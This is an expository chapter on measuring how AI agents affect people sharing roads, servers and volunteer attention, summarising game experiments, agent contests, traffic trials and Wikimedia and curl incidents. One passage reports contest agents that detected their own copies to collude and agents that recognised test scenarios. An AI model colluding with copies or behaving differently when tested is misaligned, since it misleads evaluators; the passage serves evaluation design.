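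### The same bot with two labels

People may treat a group differently just because they think it includes a machine. Mutzner and colleagues tested this in a game where four players each receive 100 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players, so each token returns only 0.375 to its giver and a selfish player keeps all 100.

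Every group had three people and one scripted bot. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was a person and others that it was an AI. The bot gave all its tokens, gave none, or matched the group's average from the previous round. After each of ten rounds, people saw only the group's total contribution and their own earnings.

The label had no detectable effect on how much people gave. The 236 people in the final sample gave roughly 40 to 50 tokens at the start and 30 to 40 at the end, whichever label they saw. Groups with the AI label gave an estimated 0.4 fewer tokens, with a 90% interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. The researchers concluded that any effect was smaller than five tokens, although they hadn't registered this test or the five-token limit in advance.

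The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated people in the same group as independent. The 236 people came from about 80 groups, and group members reacted to the same totals. If contributions within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be about 18% wider but still within the five-token limit, so the main finding would hold.

But this finding is about the effect of a label. Every group contained a bot, so the experiment can't show what changes when an agent replaces a person in a group of four people. The bot also couldn't adapt, and people always outnumbered it three to one. According to Mutzner and colleagues, other researchers found that people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

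People also had little chance to react to the bot in particular, because they saw only totals and couldn't tell whether a low total came from the bot or from another person. People contributed similar amounts whether the bot gave everything or nothing. Of the 236 people, 44 said they had doubted whether the group was as described, but the result was similar without them.

An agent can affect people's payoffs without changing their behaviour, and a tester who measures only people's contributions would miss this effect. A bot that gave all its tokens added 37.5 tokens per round to each person's earnings, while one that gave nothing added none. Over ten rounds, the difference was 375 tokens per person, however the bot was labelled.

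### Agents that help people coordinate

In earlier experiments, Shirado and Christakis (2017) found that bots whose behaviour included some randomness improved coordination among people (*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*).

Randomness would have helped on the two roads as well. If the 15 agents had each chosen a road by coin toss and the five people had split about evenly, trips would have averaged about 62 minutes instead of 71, and the agents' own trips would have been about 18 minutes shorter. Randomizing helps with crowding, where agents do harm by acting alike, but it would not save a fishery from agents that take too much on average.

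### Agents that people can exploit

People may exploit an agent that shows restraint. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), cited by Ezaki and colleagues, found in *Algorithm exploitation* that people readily take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate.

When the company held back two of the four pumps at the well, the independent farmers pumped more and earned twice as much as the company's customers. But on the roads, people's self-interest also shortened the agents' trips. So a tester can't judge from one kind of resource whether people will exploit an agent, or how much harm that will do.

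In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) looked for a rule that would make people cooperate out of self-interest. They simulated the players and let higher-earning strategies spread over 10,000 generations. In groups of five, each player either contributes 1 to a shared fund or keeps it. The fund is multiplied by r and split equally among all five. Each player gets back r/5 from their own contribution, so a player loses by contributing unless r is at least 5.

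Agents that always contributed did not change this calculation, because players received more but still gained by keeping their own money. When players could control the agents around them, they evolved to keep their own money and make the agents contribute.

Only agents that copied the player made cooperation easier. Suppose two of a player's four partners are such agents. If the player contributes, so do they, and the player gets back 3r/5. Contributing now pays once r reaches about 1.7. In general, with k partners and a fraction ρ of them copying the player, the threshold is

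r = (k + 1) / (ρk + 1)

The formula suggests another reason why the bot's strategy mattered so little in the label experiment. With a factor of 1.5, at least 56% of a player's three partners, meaning two of them, would have to copy that player. The experiment had only one bot, and at most it matched the average of the whole group.

The model is only a rough guide to how people behave. Its agents copy a player immediately and without error, while a real agent would first have to observe what the person did. People also gave 30 to 50 tokens in the label experiment, although giving never increased their own earnings. A trial could test the idea by comparing agents that always contribute with agents that copy a person's last contribution, in groups where people can see what each agent did.

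Copying would be harmful on a crowded road. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between two roads, and three agents copy each person's choice. The 20 drivers then move in five blocks of four, and the average trip takes 68 minutes, compared with 62 if all 20 tossed their own coins.

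## Scoring an agent by its effect on the group

A mixed group's result depends on everyone in it, so it doesn't show how well any one member behaved. Suppose one of the four farmers at the well hands the pump to an AI agent. The other three each pump for 15 hours if they are careful, or 24 if they are selfish.

| Each other farmer pumps | Agent pumps | Agent earns | Each other farmer earns | Group earns |
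|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 15 hours | 900 | 900 | 3,600 |
| 15 hours | 24 hours | 1,224 | 765 | 3,519 |
| 24 hours | 15 hours | 495 | 792 | 2,871 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 576 | 576 | 2,304 |

A tester who saw the greedy agent only in the careful group (total 3,519) and the restrained agent only in the selfish group (total 2,871) would prefer the greedy one. Comparing both agents in the same group corrects this mistake. Restraint raises the careful group's total by 81 and the selfish group's by 567. It also leaves the agent's own user with 324 less in the careful group and 81 less in the selfish group, so a useful score has to show the effects on both the group and the user.

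### Changing one seat at a time

The focal agent is the one the tester wants to score, and the background population is the fixed set of other participants around it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a background population and use it for every agent in the comparison.
2. Run each group twice, once with the focal agent in a seat and once with a reference participant there, such as a person or a simple rule. Keep everything else the same.
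3. Repeat the test with the agent in more of the seats.
4. Report how the swap changed the group's total, the focal agents' average payoff and everyone else's average payoff.
5. Give the uncertainty, counting each pair of groups as one observation.

People can't play a game twice as if for the first time, so if the background includes people, the tester has to assign them at random to the two versions.

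The third step matters because harm often appears only when an agent becomes common, as in the rush on the clinic's booking system.

For the last step, suppose the swap lengthens trips by an average of 3 minutes across eight pairs of groups, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The standard error is 4/√8, or about 1.4 minutes. The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 6.3 minutes, which includes zero, so the tester can't yet rule out that the agent makes no difference.

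### Melting Pot and the treatment of strangers

This procedure builds on work with agents that learn by trial and reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios. The paper uses self-driving cars to explain why such tests are needed. A manufacturer can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and the proportion may change from day to day.

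Each scenario combines a "substrate" (the map and rules) with a background population. Agents may practise on the substrate without limit, but they meet the background population only in the test. The 21 substrates include an orchard where apples stop growing back if players strip a patch bare, and Clean Up, where berries stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. One of the background players in Clean Up cleans only if others do.

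Focal agents outnumber background players in resident mode and are the minority in visitor mode. In a third mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. In a chemistry game, one type of agent did well alongside the agents it had trained with but badly among copies of itself, because each agent had learned a specialised job. This mode is useful for testing assistants, since thousands of them may run on the same model.

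Melting Pot's main score is the focal agents' average payoff, which leaves out the background players. The researchers rescale it so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. Unlike welfare efficiency, this scale shifts whenever somebody adds a new best or worst agent, and a score of 1 may still be far from the best possible result. The researchers expected agents trained directly on the test scenario for their own reward to score highest, but in the orchard and in Clean Up, those agents did poorly because they were too selfish.

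The ranking of agents depended on whose payoffs were counted. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the group's average reward. With strangers, these agents usually earned less than selfish ones. Many had only ever played with cooperative partners, so defectors could exploit them. Yet background players earned more on average when placed with these agents. The researchers treat the background players' payoffs as a secondary measure, but note that they may indicate how an agent would affect people. When people need the shared resource, the background players' payoffs should be part of the main result.

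Another secondary measure shows how equally the background players share their earnings. According to the paper, this measure is 0 when only one player earns anything, but its formula gives 1/m for m players. With four players, the most unequal result possible therefore scores 0.25.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the focal and background populations and lets the tester assign different roles to the players.

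### A contest for language-model agents

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to agents that act through text. It reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, and the teams supplied only the code around it. The settings included friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike and villages negotiating a common defence. A language model decided what happened after each action.

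The protocol scores an agent by the proportion of the group that ends up cooperating. In the contest, agents earned points for their own results. The organisers reasoned that an agent could do well in these settings only by finding deals that also benefited others. An agent's own results are a fair measure of cooperation only if the organisers were right about the settings. If agents at the well were scored by their own results, the greedy agent in the careful group would get the highest score.

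The organisers rescaled the points so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average score was 0.43. Only five entries did clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Entries did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points, although these estimates come from only 14 test scenarios.

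The ranking also depended on the partners. The organisers used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another. The entry that led the first phase had a rating of 1588, but it dropped to 1433 and came last in the final against the rest of the top five and the baseline. The entry that had been fourth won. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.14 across the six finalists, so the first-phase order was almost no use for predicting the final order. The top entries had been close together in the first phase, and three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth instead of last. Still, a tester who used only one set of partners could have chosen an agent that did poorly with others.

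### What happens when users copy success

Both of these tests score agents in small groups. Willis and colleagues built much larger ones from strategies that language models had written in advance as code. They used three games, each lasting 20 rounds, in which players see only how many others cooperated in the round before:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps a point or contributes it. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players.
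- In the collective risk game, each player also keeps or contributes a point. If at least half of them contribute, everyone receives 2 points.
- In the common-pool game, each player takes a small or a large share of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the large share at once, nothing is left.

For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one. The prompts used four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". For all three models, the strategies written under the word "collective" in the common-pool game were closer to the selfish strategies than to the altruistic, benevolent and prosocial ones.

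The researchers then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from one model's strategies, varying the proportion of selfish ones, and ran 200 random groups for each mixture. Welfare fell as the proportion of selfish strategies rose, but at different points for different models. In the public goods game, it collapsed for Claude and GPT when the share of collective strategies dropped to about 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, apparently because its selfish strategies cooperated more often in the first round, which encouraged the other players to keep cooperating.

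In the collective risk game, too much cooperation also lowers welfare. With 64 players, the group earns most when exactly 32 contribute. If all 64 contribute, the welfare efficiency is 0.75, because half the contributions are wasted. If nobody contributes, it is 0.24 rather than 0, because the worst case is 31 players contributing and missing the target by one.

Finally, the researchers simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. After playing four games, each user compares results with another random user, and is more likely to copy that user's choice if that user earned more. The table shows the averages over 100 runs, at the end of 2,000 such generations.

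| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 0.65 | 11% | 0.04 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 0.57 | 9% | 0.23 |
| Common pool | 56% | 0.91 | 19% | 0.15 |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in every game. The 0.23 in the collective risk game is close to what the group would get if nobody contributed.

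The rules of the common-pool game suggest that group size matters so much because a lone greedy player gains far more in a large group and barely reduces what each of the others earns. If everyone always takes the small share, each player earns 40 points over the game. In a group of four, a lone player who always takes the large share earns about 46 and leaves the others with 23 each. In a group of 64, that player earns about 79, and the others still get 39 each. These figures assume that the others keep taking the small share.

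The most robust model did not attract the most users. In the public goods game with groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with selfish GPT strategies, although groups using those strategies had earned almost the lowest total possible. A tester should therefore also report whether an agent's user earns more or less than the other participants. If a considerate agent earns its user less than the others get, people may replace it with a greedier one.

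The results held when users played more games before copying, and stronger imitation mostly worsened outcomes in large groups. But in groups of four playing the common-pool game, stronger imitation raised efficiency to 0.94 while the share of collective users fell to 12%. Gemini's selfish strategies had become dominant, and they happen to preserve the stock in small groups, so an agent's label is a poor substitute for measuring what it does.

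Willis and colleagues say the simulation shows the outcome copying leads to, but not how quickly. Real users also have habits and loyalties, and switching takes effort. The strategies couldn't communicate, and nobody revised them during a game.

### A worked score for the mixed roads

The mixed road trial by Ezaki and colleagues, in which people and GPT-5.4-mini agents chose between two equal roads, has the figures needed for a full score. The average trip takes 60 minutes at best and 100 at worst, so

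welfare efficiency = (100 − average trip) / 40

By this measure, groups of 20 drivers scored 0.97 when 5 were agents, 0.95 when 10 were, and 0.73 when 15 were. Groups of agents alone scored about 0.10, and groups of people alone, who received the same traffic message, scored 0.96. Twenty drivers tossing coins would score 0.95, so even 0.73 is a poor score.

The next table gives the average number of minutes added to each trip, compared with the 61.8 minutes that people averaged in groups without agents. A negative number means a shorter trip.

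| Agents among 20 drivers | Efficiency | Whole group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 0.95 | +0.1 | −4.6 | +4.7 |
| 15 | 0.73 | +9.2 | −18.3 | +18.4 |

The efficiency score doesn't show these opposite changes, even at ten agents. At 15 agents, the people together save about 92 minutes each morning while the agents lose 276, so the group loses about 185 minutes. A tester who measured only the effect on people would therefore call these agents a benefit, while one who measured only the agents' own trips would call them a failure.

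Dividing the 185 minutes by 15 gives an average of about 12 minutes added per agent, but almost all of the added time comes after the tenth agent. The first ten agents add about one minute in total, and the next five add about 37 minutes each.

The half-minute gain with five agents is too small to credit to the agents, but the 18-minute differences are large enough. If every driver chose by coin toss, the comparison between eight mixed groups and six human groups would have a standard error of about a quarter of a minute, and real groups probably vary more.

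### How a score can mislead

Some scores reward restraint even when it doesn't help the group. In the collective risk game with 64 players, one more contribution adds 127 points to the group's total if exactly 31 others contribute, and otherwise lowers it by one point. Scoring an agent by how often it contributes would therefore mostly reward waste. Similarly, when a server has free places, a score that rewards holding back would favor an agent that leaves jobs undone. Testers can avoid this by scoring the change in the group's payoff, including what the group loses when capacity goes unused.

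An agent can also score badly because of its partners. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined GovSim's lake, the fish stock collapsed with GPT-4-turbo agents but not with DeepSeek-V3 agents, so the newcomer alone didn't explain the collapse. Testing several agents in the same four seats shows which losses the focal agents could have prevented and which their partners made inevitable.

The opposite mistake is to mark down an agent for being exploited. At the well, the restrained agent in the selfish group earns 14% less than a selfish one would, while the group earns 25% more. A score based on the agent's own payoff counts only the loss. But if the tester looks only at the group, no one notices that the agent's user lost out so that everyone else could gain. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will need to adjust how selfish they are to the situation. The tester can check for this by testing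 the same agent with both careful and selfish partners.

An agent under test can recognise a textbook game, just as simulated people can. Willis and colleagues put the name of the public goods game in the heading of their prompt. Almost all the selfish strategies stopped cooperating in the last round, as textbooks recommend. Agents might behave differently in an unfamiliar service with no announced end.

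Agents can also recognise the test. Smith and colleagues describe one contest entry that tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and another that looked for likely colluders and switched strategy when it found them. Both finished below the baseline, so these tactics didn't help them much. A more successful version could look cooperative in groups of its own copies and treat everyone else differently. Several contestants also reported that their agents scored much higher on the public practice scenarios than on the hidden ones. Testers should keep some scenarios secret and include groups in which the focal agent has no copies.

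Averages can hide rare collapses. An average efficiency of 0.95 may mean that every run went fairly well, or that 19 runs were perfect and one scored zero. That one failure matters more in a fishery, where the fish may never recover, than on a road, where the congestion clears within hours. The tester should therefore also report the worst runs and how often the resource collapsed.

Even a spotless record proves little if it is short. If a resource survives all n runs, the true chance of collapse could still be as high as

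1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 45% after five runs, 14% after 20 and 1.5% after 200. An assistant that serves a thousand separate groups could cause 15 collapses even at that last rate.

### Do scores predict anything?

A score is most useful if it predicts how well an agent works outside the test. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested for this in 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model played six games, usually in two groups of five copies. Copies of the same model then worked as research teams that analysed invented data, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report. All the teams in a project shared one computing budget, so heavy use by early teams left less for later ones.

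Another language model graded the reports from 0 to 1 on accuracy, quality and completeness. The researchers ran more than 17,000 projects and checked whether behaviour in the games predicted the grades after allowing for model size and scores on ability tests. The table shows how much each grade changes when a model's behaviour in a game is one standard deviation higher.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
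|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger withdrawals for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | No clear effect |
| More taken when players can punish one another | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Only the withdrawals are related in the same direction to all three grades. They come from a game in which players take units from a shared pool to do their part of a job, and the reward depends on every team doing well enough. If all ten players withdraw the same whole number of units, six each is the least that lets the project succeed, and anything more is wasted. The researchers link large withdrawals to greed and disengagement, but these withdrawals may instead reflect overspending, which would also hurt a research team on a budget.

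The results for the common pool are harder to believe. A change of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 is very large, and the version with punishment shows an almost equal change in the opposite direction. Large opposite changes like these often appear when two measures are too closely related for a statistical analysis to separate them. A model that takes one standard deviation more in both versions would gain only about 0.13 in quality.

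The large number of projects also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A model's behaviour in the games is the same in all its projects, so there are only 41 models to compare, and the analysis uses 11 characteristics of each. The published equation has no term for other differences between models, which probably makes its margins of error too small. The grades are also uncertain, because a second language model agreed closely with the first on quality but much less on accuracy (a correlation of 0.59).

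Kumar and colleagues claim only that the games predict performance, not that cooperative behaviour causes it. They recommend the games as a quick way to screen models, since playing all six once takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one research project. Testers should first check whether the games predict the results of models not used in the analysis. The study involved no people, and its agents worked towards a common goal, so it can't show whether a game score would predict how an assistant treats strangers who need the same appointment.

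## Following agents into real roads, websites and volunteer projects

People and machines already compete for road space, server capacity and volunteers' time. These cases can show whether models' predictions hold in practice, but the evidence is uneven. Traffic researchers planned their tests and measured the results, while operators of websites and software projects usually looked for a cause only after they noticed the damage.

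### One automated car on a ring track

In dense traffic, small differences in speed can grow into stop-and-go waves that travel backwards along the road. A driver who speeds up to close a gap and then brakes makes the wave worse for everyone behind. Mathematical models predicted that a few smoothly driven cars could reduce these waves for all the others.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre single-lane circular track. One car could control its own speed, and people drove the rest. The researchers told the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out stop-and-go waves themselves. Waves appeared in every experiment, and the researchers then switched the automated car to smooth driving.

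Engineers had built the car's controllers for this single task and tuned them in simulation, using a model of human drivers fitted to data, and in tests of one car following another. The controllers were not language-model agents, so the experiment can't show how an assistant would carry out a user's instruction.

The table compares the period when waves first appeared with the best period of smooth driving.

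| Who set the smooth car's speed | Standard deviation of speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a target speed from an observer | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained human driver | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Program that worked out its own target | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

Traffic became calmer, as the models had predicted, but looking only at the best period overstates the benefit. In the first experiment, the researchers tried four target speeds, and a wave came back at the highest, which was slightly faster than the traffic's average.

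The increase in cars per hour is also doubtful. In the same experiment, traffic flowed fastest after the human driver took over again, at 2,133 cars an hour compared with 2,085 under the best control. The drivers may have sped up with practice. Each experiment was a single run of seven to ten minutes.

The second row shows that a person can do much of the job without automation. A driver who keeps to the average speed covers the same distance in the same time with less braking. The driver therefore loses nothing by helping, whereas the farmer who showed restraint at the well earned less.

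### The same idea on a Nashville highway

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes this as the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. Engineers designed all the controllers for this purpose, some using reinforcement learning and others using traffic models.

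Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, used roadside cameras to track traffic on all four lanes around one of the 100 cars. The variance of speed was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the 50% figure can't be compared directly with the first column of the table. Converted to variance, the ring-track reductions are 75% to 96%, so the effect on the highway was clearly smaller.

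The car's calming effect also faded with distance, and waves appeared again about 600 metres behind it. The ring track couldn't have revealed this limit because no car on it could be that far behind. If a lane carries one car every 25 metres, a 600-metre stretch holds 24 cars. Keeping that stretch calm would take about one automated car in 24, or 4%, in every lane. The researchers expected automated cars to make up only 1% to 3% of traffic in the Nashville test.

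The comparison covers only one car on one morning, and the traffic behind it might have been calmer anyway. Multiplying the result by 100 would not give a reliable estimate of what the whole fleet achieved.

The front sensor also lost its signal several times, which would not happen in a clean simulation. Adding such faults in training may help. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* also describes a roundabout test with scaled-down vehicles, in which a controller with noise added to its readings and actions cut travel time by 5% compared with one without noise.

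The models therefore correctly predicted the direction of the effect on both the track and the highway, but forecasting the highway results from the ring-track figures would have overestimated the effect. Such a forecast also covers only how cars follow one another, whereas the agents in the two-road experiments caused delays by choosing the same route.

### Crawlers and the cost of an unpopular page

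Wikipedia's readers and editors share its servers with crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. According to Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media grew by 50% from January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Some later summaries by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, leave out the word "multimedia", so the increase appears to apply to all traffic.

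Bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. In a simple crowding game, every request adds the same load, so bots would cause about 35% of it.

The difference comes from where Wikimedia stores its pages. People tend to read the same popular articles, and regional data centres keep copies of them. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from a main data centre. On these figures, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive to serve.

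Crawlers also use up spare capacity that people need on unusual days. After Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people played a 90-minute video of one of his debates that Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. Some of its connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues say the constant load from crawlers leaves less room for such surges. A test that covered only ordinary days would miss this effect.

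### A five-day outage

The Wikidata Query Service lets anyone search a free database of facts that Wikipedia also uses. On 7 May 2026, crawlers began overloading the service. Wikimedia's engineers recorded how the damage spread in a public log, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026).

Queries timed out first. The overloaded service then began refusing requests, including those from the Wikimedia program that keeps the service's data up to date. As the data became stale, a safeguard began slowing requests to Wikidata itself, so crawlers that only read data obstructed people and programs trying to edit it. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out and that six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

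On Friday, 8 May, the engineers limited the heaviest users they could find in a sample of one in every 128 requests, but the outage lasted through the weekend. On Monday they examined the service's full logs and found a crawler that the sample had missed. Once they limited it, timeouts returned to normal.

A sample like this can easily miss a program that sends a few very demanding queries. If each query has a 1 in 128 chance of being selected, a program that sends 100 queries has a 46% chance of not appearing in the sample.

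In October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in *OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) that agents it believed OpenAI operated had sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service. The Foundation said only that this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. That caution is reasonable because the service runs on old database software that had struggled with Wikidata's growth for years. During an earlier overload, recorded in Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025), the engineers' usual tools showed no obviously abusive traffic.

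### One firm's decision or many small ones

Suppose a website can answer 1,000 requests a minute and people send 400. If one company sets its crawler to send 900, the total is 1,300 and the site turns away 300. The company's policy caused the overload, and changing that policy would end it.

The total is the same if 30 assistants with different owners each send 30 requests, but then no single owner can solve the problem, because removing one assistant still leaves 1,270 requests. This overload emerges from many separate choices, as the rush on the clinic's booking system did.

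The agents can then make the problem worse. If they resend every refused request a minute later, the site receives 1,600 requests in the second minute and 1,900 in the third, although nobody wants more information than before.

Real cases don't always fit into one category. Collecting training data is a company's deliberate policy, but Willis and colleagues noted that the crawlers that knocked small code-hosting sites offline belonged to competing companies. Even one company may not know how much it downloads in total. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams at a large company may each download the same data.

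Wikimedia attributes some of its traffic to OpenAI and calls this activity unauthorised. OpenAI has admitted that its agents behaved unpredictably, so the load may not have been anyone's policy. But Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had used its systems to coordinate. Many agents from one company can overload a service without responding to one another, so this incident doesn't confirm the predictions about groups drawn from the games.

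### Limits, prices and false names

Wikimedia has responded by blocking crawlers, limiting how fast programs may send requests and selling companies a separate service for heavy use. In March 2026, it announced limits across all its APIs, the channels through which programs request data (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Add support for new global API limits*, 2026). Clubic's *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (2026) reports that the foundation plans better bot detection and tighter limits on the heaviest use.

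A price could work like the toll at the well, but only if the operator can tell who should pay. Petrillo and Müller point out that crawlers can use false names, and some ignore the site's instructions or get around its limits. Measures against them can therefore also affect harmless programs. On the developers' mailing list Wikitech-l (2026), a volunteer worried that contributors might give up small projects if they first had to negotiate an exemption. Wikimedia replied that existing exemptions and generous limits for logged-in users should cover most cases.

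Some critics think Wikimedia's own rules are part of the cause. In a comment under the reprinted post by Mueller and colleagues, an editor called HaeB noted that Wikimedia offers bulk downloads of its text but had not offered bulk downloads of its media files for over a decade. Anyone who wanted the whole media collection had to request the files one by one.

A rule announced in April 2025 limited such downloads to 25 megabits a second, which is about 270 gigabytes a day. The collection had 144 million files. If they averaged 3 megabytes each, a full copy would take more than four years at that speed. A limit that strict protects the servers, but it gives companies that want a copy sooner a reason to evade it.

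Müller replied that a bulk download might help researchers but would not necessarily stop companies from crawling. Companies prefer tools that work on any website, and Wikimedia sees them crawling content it already offers in bulk. An operator could test both explanations by offering a bulk download and checking whether crawlers request those files less often.

### Bug reports that cost nothing to write

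Volunteer software projects can run short of attention in the same way. In 2019, the curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data, began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the rewards in January 2026 because of a flood of poor reports, many written with AI.

Suppose the reward is $1,000 and a careless report has a 1 in 200 chance of earning it. Sending the report is then worth $5 on average to the sender, which is too little for a day's work but plenty for a minute with a chatbot. The maintainers may need hours to show that the report is wrong, and the sender doesn't have to compensate them. As in Gordon's fishery, more users enter when entry becomes easier.

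ITPro's *Curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that curl received seven submissions within 16 hours and 20 in the first weeks of 2026. That is about ten a day during the burst and closer to one a day over the longer period. Neither figure shows how many of the reports were written by AI, or how many would have arrived without AI.

Stenberg tried milder rules first, according to the software news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

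Some AI-assisted bug reports are worth the time they take. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a news report according to which Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that led to corrections. A ban on all AI-assisted reports would have excluded these too. The useful measure is therefore the number of real flaws found per hour of volunteers' time.

Ending the rewards removes the $5, but sending a report still takes almost no effort. The model predicts fewer reports from people who want money and little change among those who want recognition. In heise online's *curl*, Stenberg said he hoped the change would slow the flow "somewhat". To check this, the project would have to compare the number and quality of reports before and after the change.

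Reviewers also spend time on code that strangers submit. The counts above cover only security reports, so maintainers worried about AI-written code have to count code submissions separately.

The overload at curl comes from many people using AI tools, each for their own reasons. It didn't require any company to decide to flood the project or any agents to interact. Stenberg blames people more than AI.

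### Where the games are too tidy

In the games run by Willis and colleagues, each player knows how many others are playing, the payoff for every choice and how many players held back in the last round. An operator rarely knows any of this. Wikimedia can measure what a company's crawler costs it but not what the data is worth to the company, so it can't calculate the Nash equilibrium or predict what price would change the company's behaviour.

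Wikipedia can't always tell which visitors are people. heise online's *Wikipedia* describes a recount of several months of traffic, which found that many bots had posed as human visitors in May and June. Until the recount, the site's records had overstated how many people were using it.

Users can also leave a shared resource. The Wikimedia Foundation says direct visits are falling as chatbots and search engines answer questions with Wikipedia's content. Having fewer readers reduces the load on the servers, which may look like an improvement even as the project loses possible editors and donors. A game with a fixed number of players doesn't include that loss.

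People can be harmed without using the resource. A curl user who has never filed a bug report is worse off if the maintainers are too busy with false reports to fix a real flaw. A score based only on the participants' payoffs would not include that harm.

Finally, the owner may change the rules while agents and people are still adapting. If traffic fell after Wikimedia introduced its limits in spring 2026, the cause could have been the limits, crawlers switching to false names, or companies already having the data they wanted.

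### What to record before and after agents arrive

An operator who wants to check a prediction has to start recording before the agents arrive. The clinic would need at least the following:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Requests from people, known agents and unidentified programs | Shows whose demand has grown |
| First attempts and repeats, counted separately | Shows whether refusals are creating extra load |
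| Server or staff time used by each type of user | Reveals users who send few but costly requests |
| Refusals and timeouts for each type | Shows whether people lose more often than agents |
| People's waiting times, including the slowest tenth, and how many give up | Reveals harm that an average can hide |
| The date of every change to rules, prices or agents | Helps to separate their effects |

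The operator should keep complete logs for at least some hours each week, because a small sample can miss a user who consumes a lot of resources. It should also report unidentified traffic as a separate category instead of counting it as human.

In the clinic's rush, 1,100 requests compete for 600 answers, so random refusals should turn away about 45% of the 1,000 requests from assistants and about 45% of the 100 from people. Suppose the log records the predicted 500 refusals, but 60 of them fall on people. People then lose 60% of their requests and assistants only 44%, so the prediction was right about the total but not about how refusals were split between the two groups.

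Now suppose refusals are random, but people become discouraged and send 60 requests a minute instead of 100. The overall refusal rate falls from 45% to 43%, which looks like a slight improvement. Only a separate count of people's requests shows that they fell by 40%.

Demand also changes for reasons unrelated to the assistants, so comparing the months before and after they arrive isn't enough to measure their effect. If people's average wait rises by six minutes at this clinic and by four at a similar clinic without assistants, a better estimate of the assistants' effect is two minutes. If the clinic can control when assistants are allowed, it should allow them in randomly chosen weeks, so that a flu outbreak is no more likely to fall in a week with assistants than in one without.
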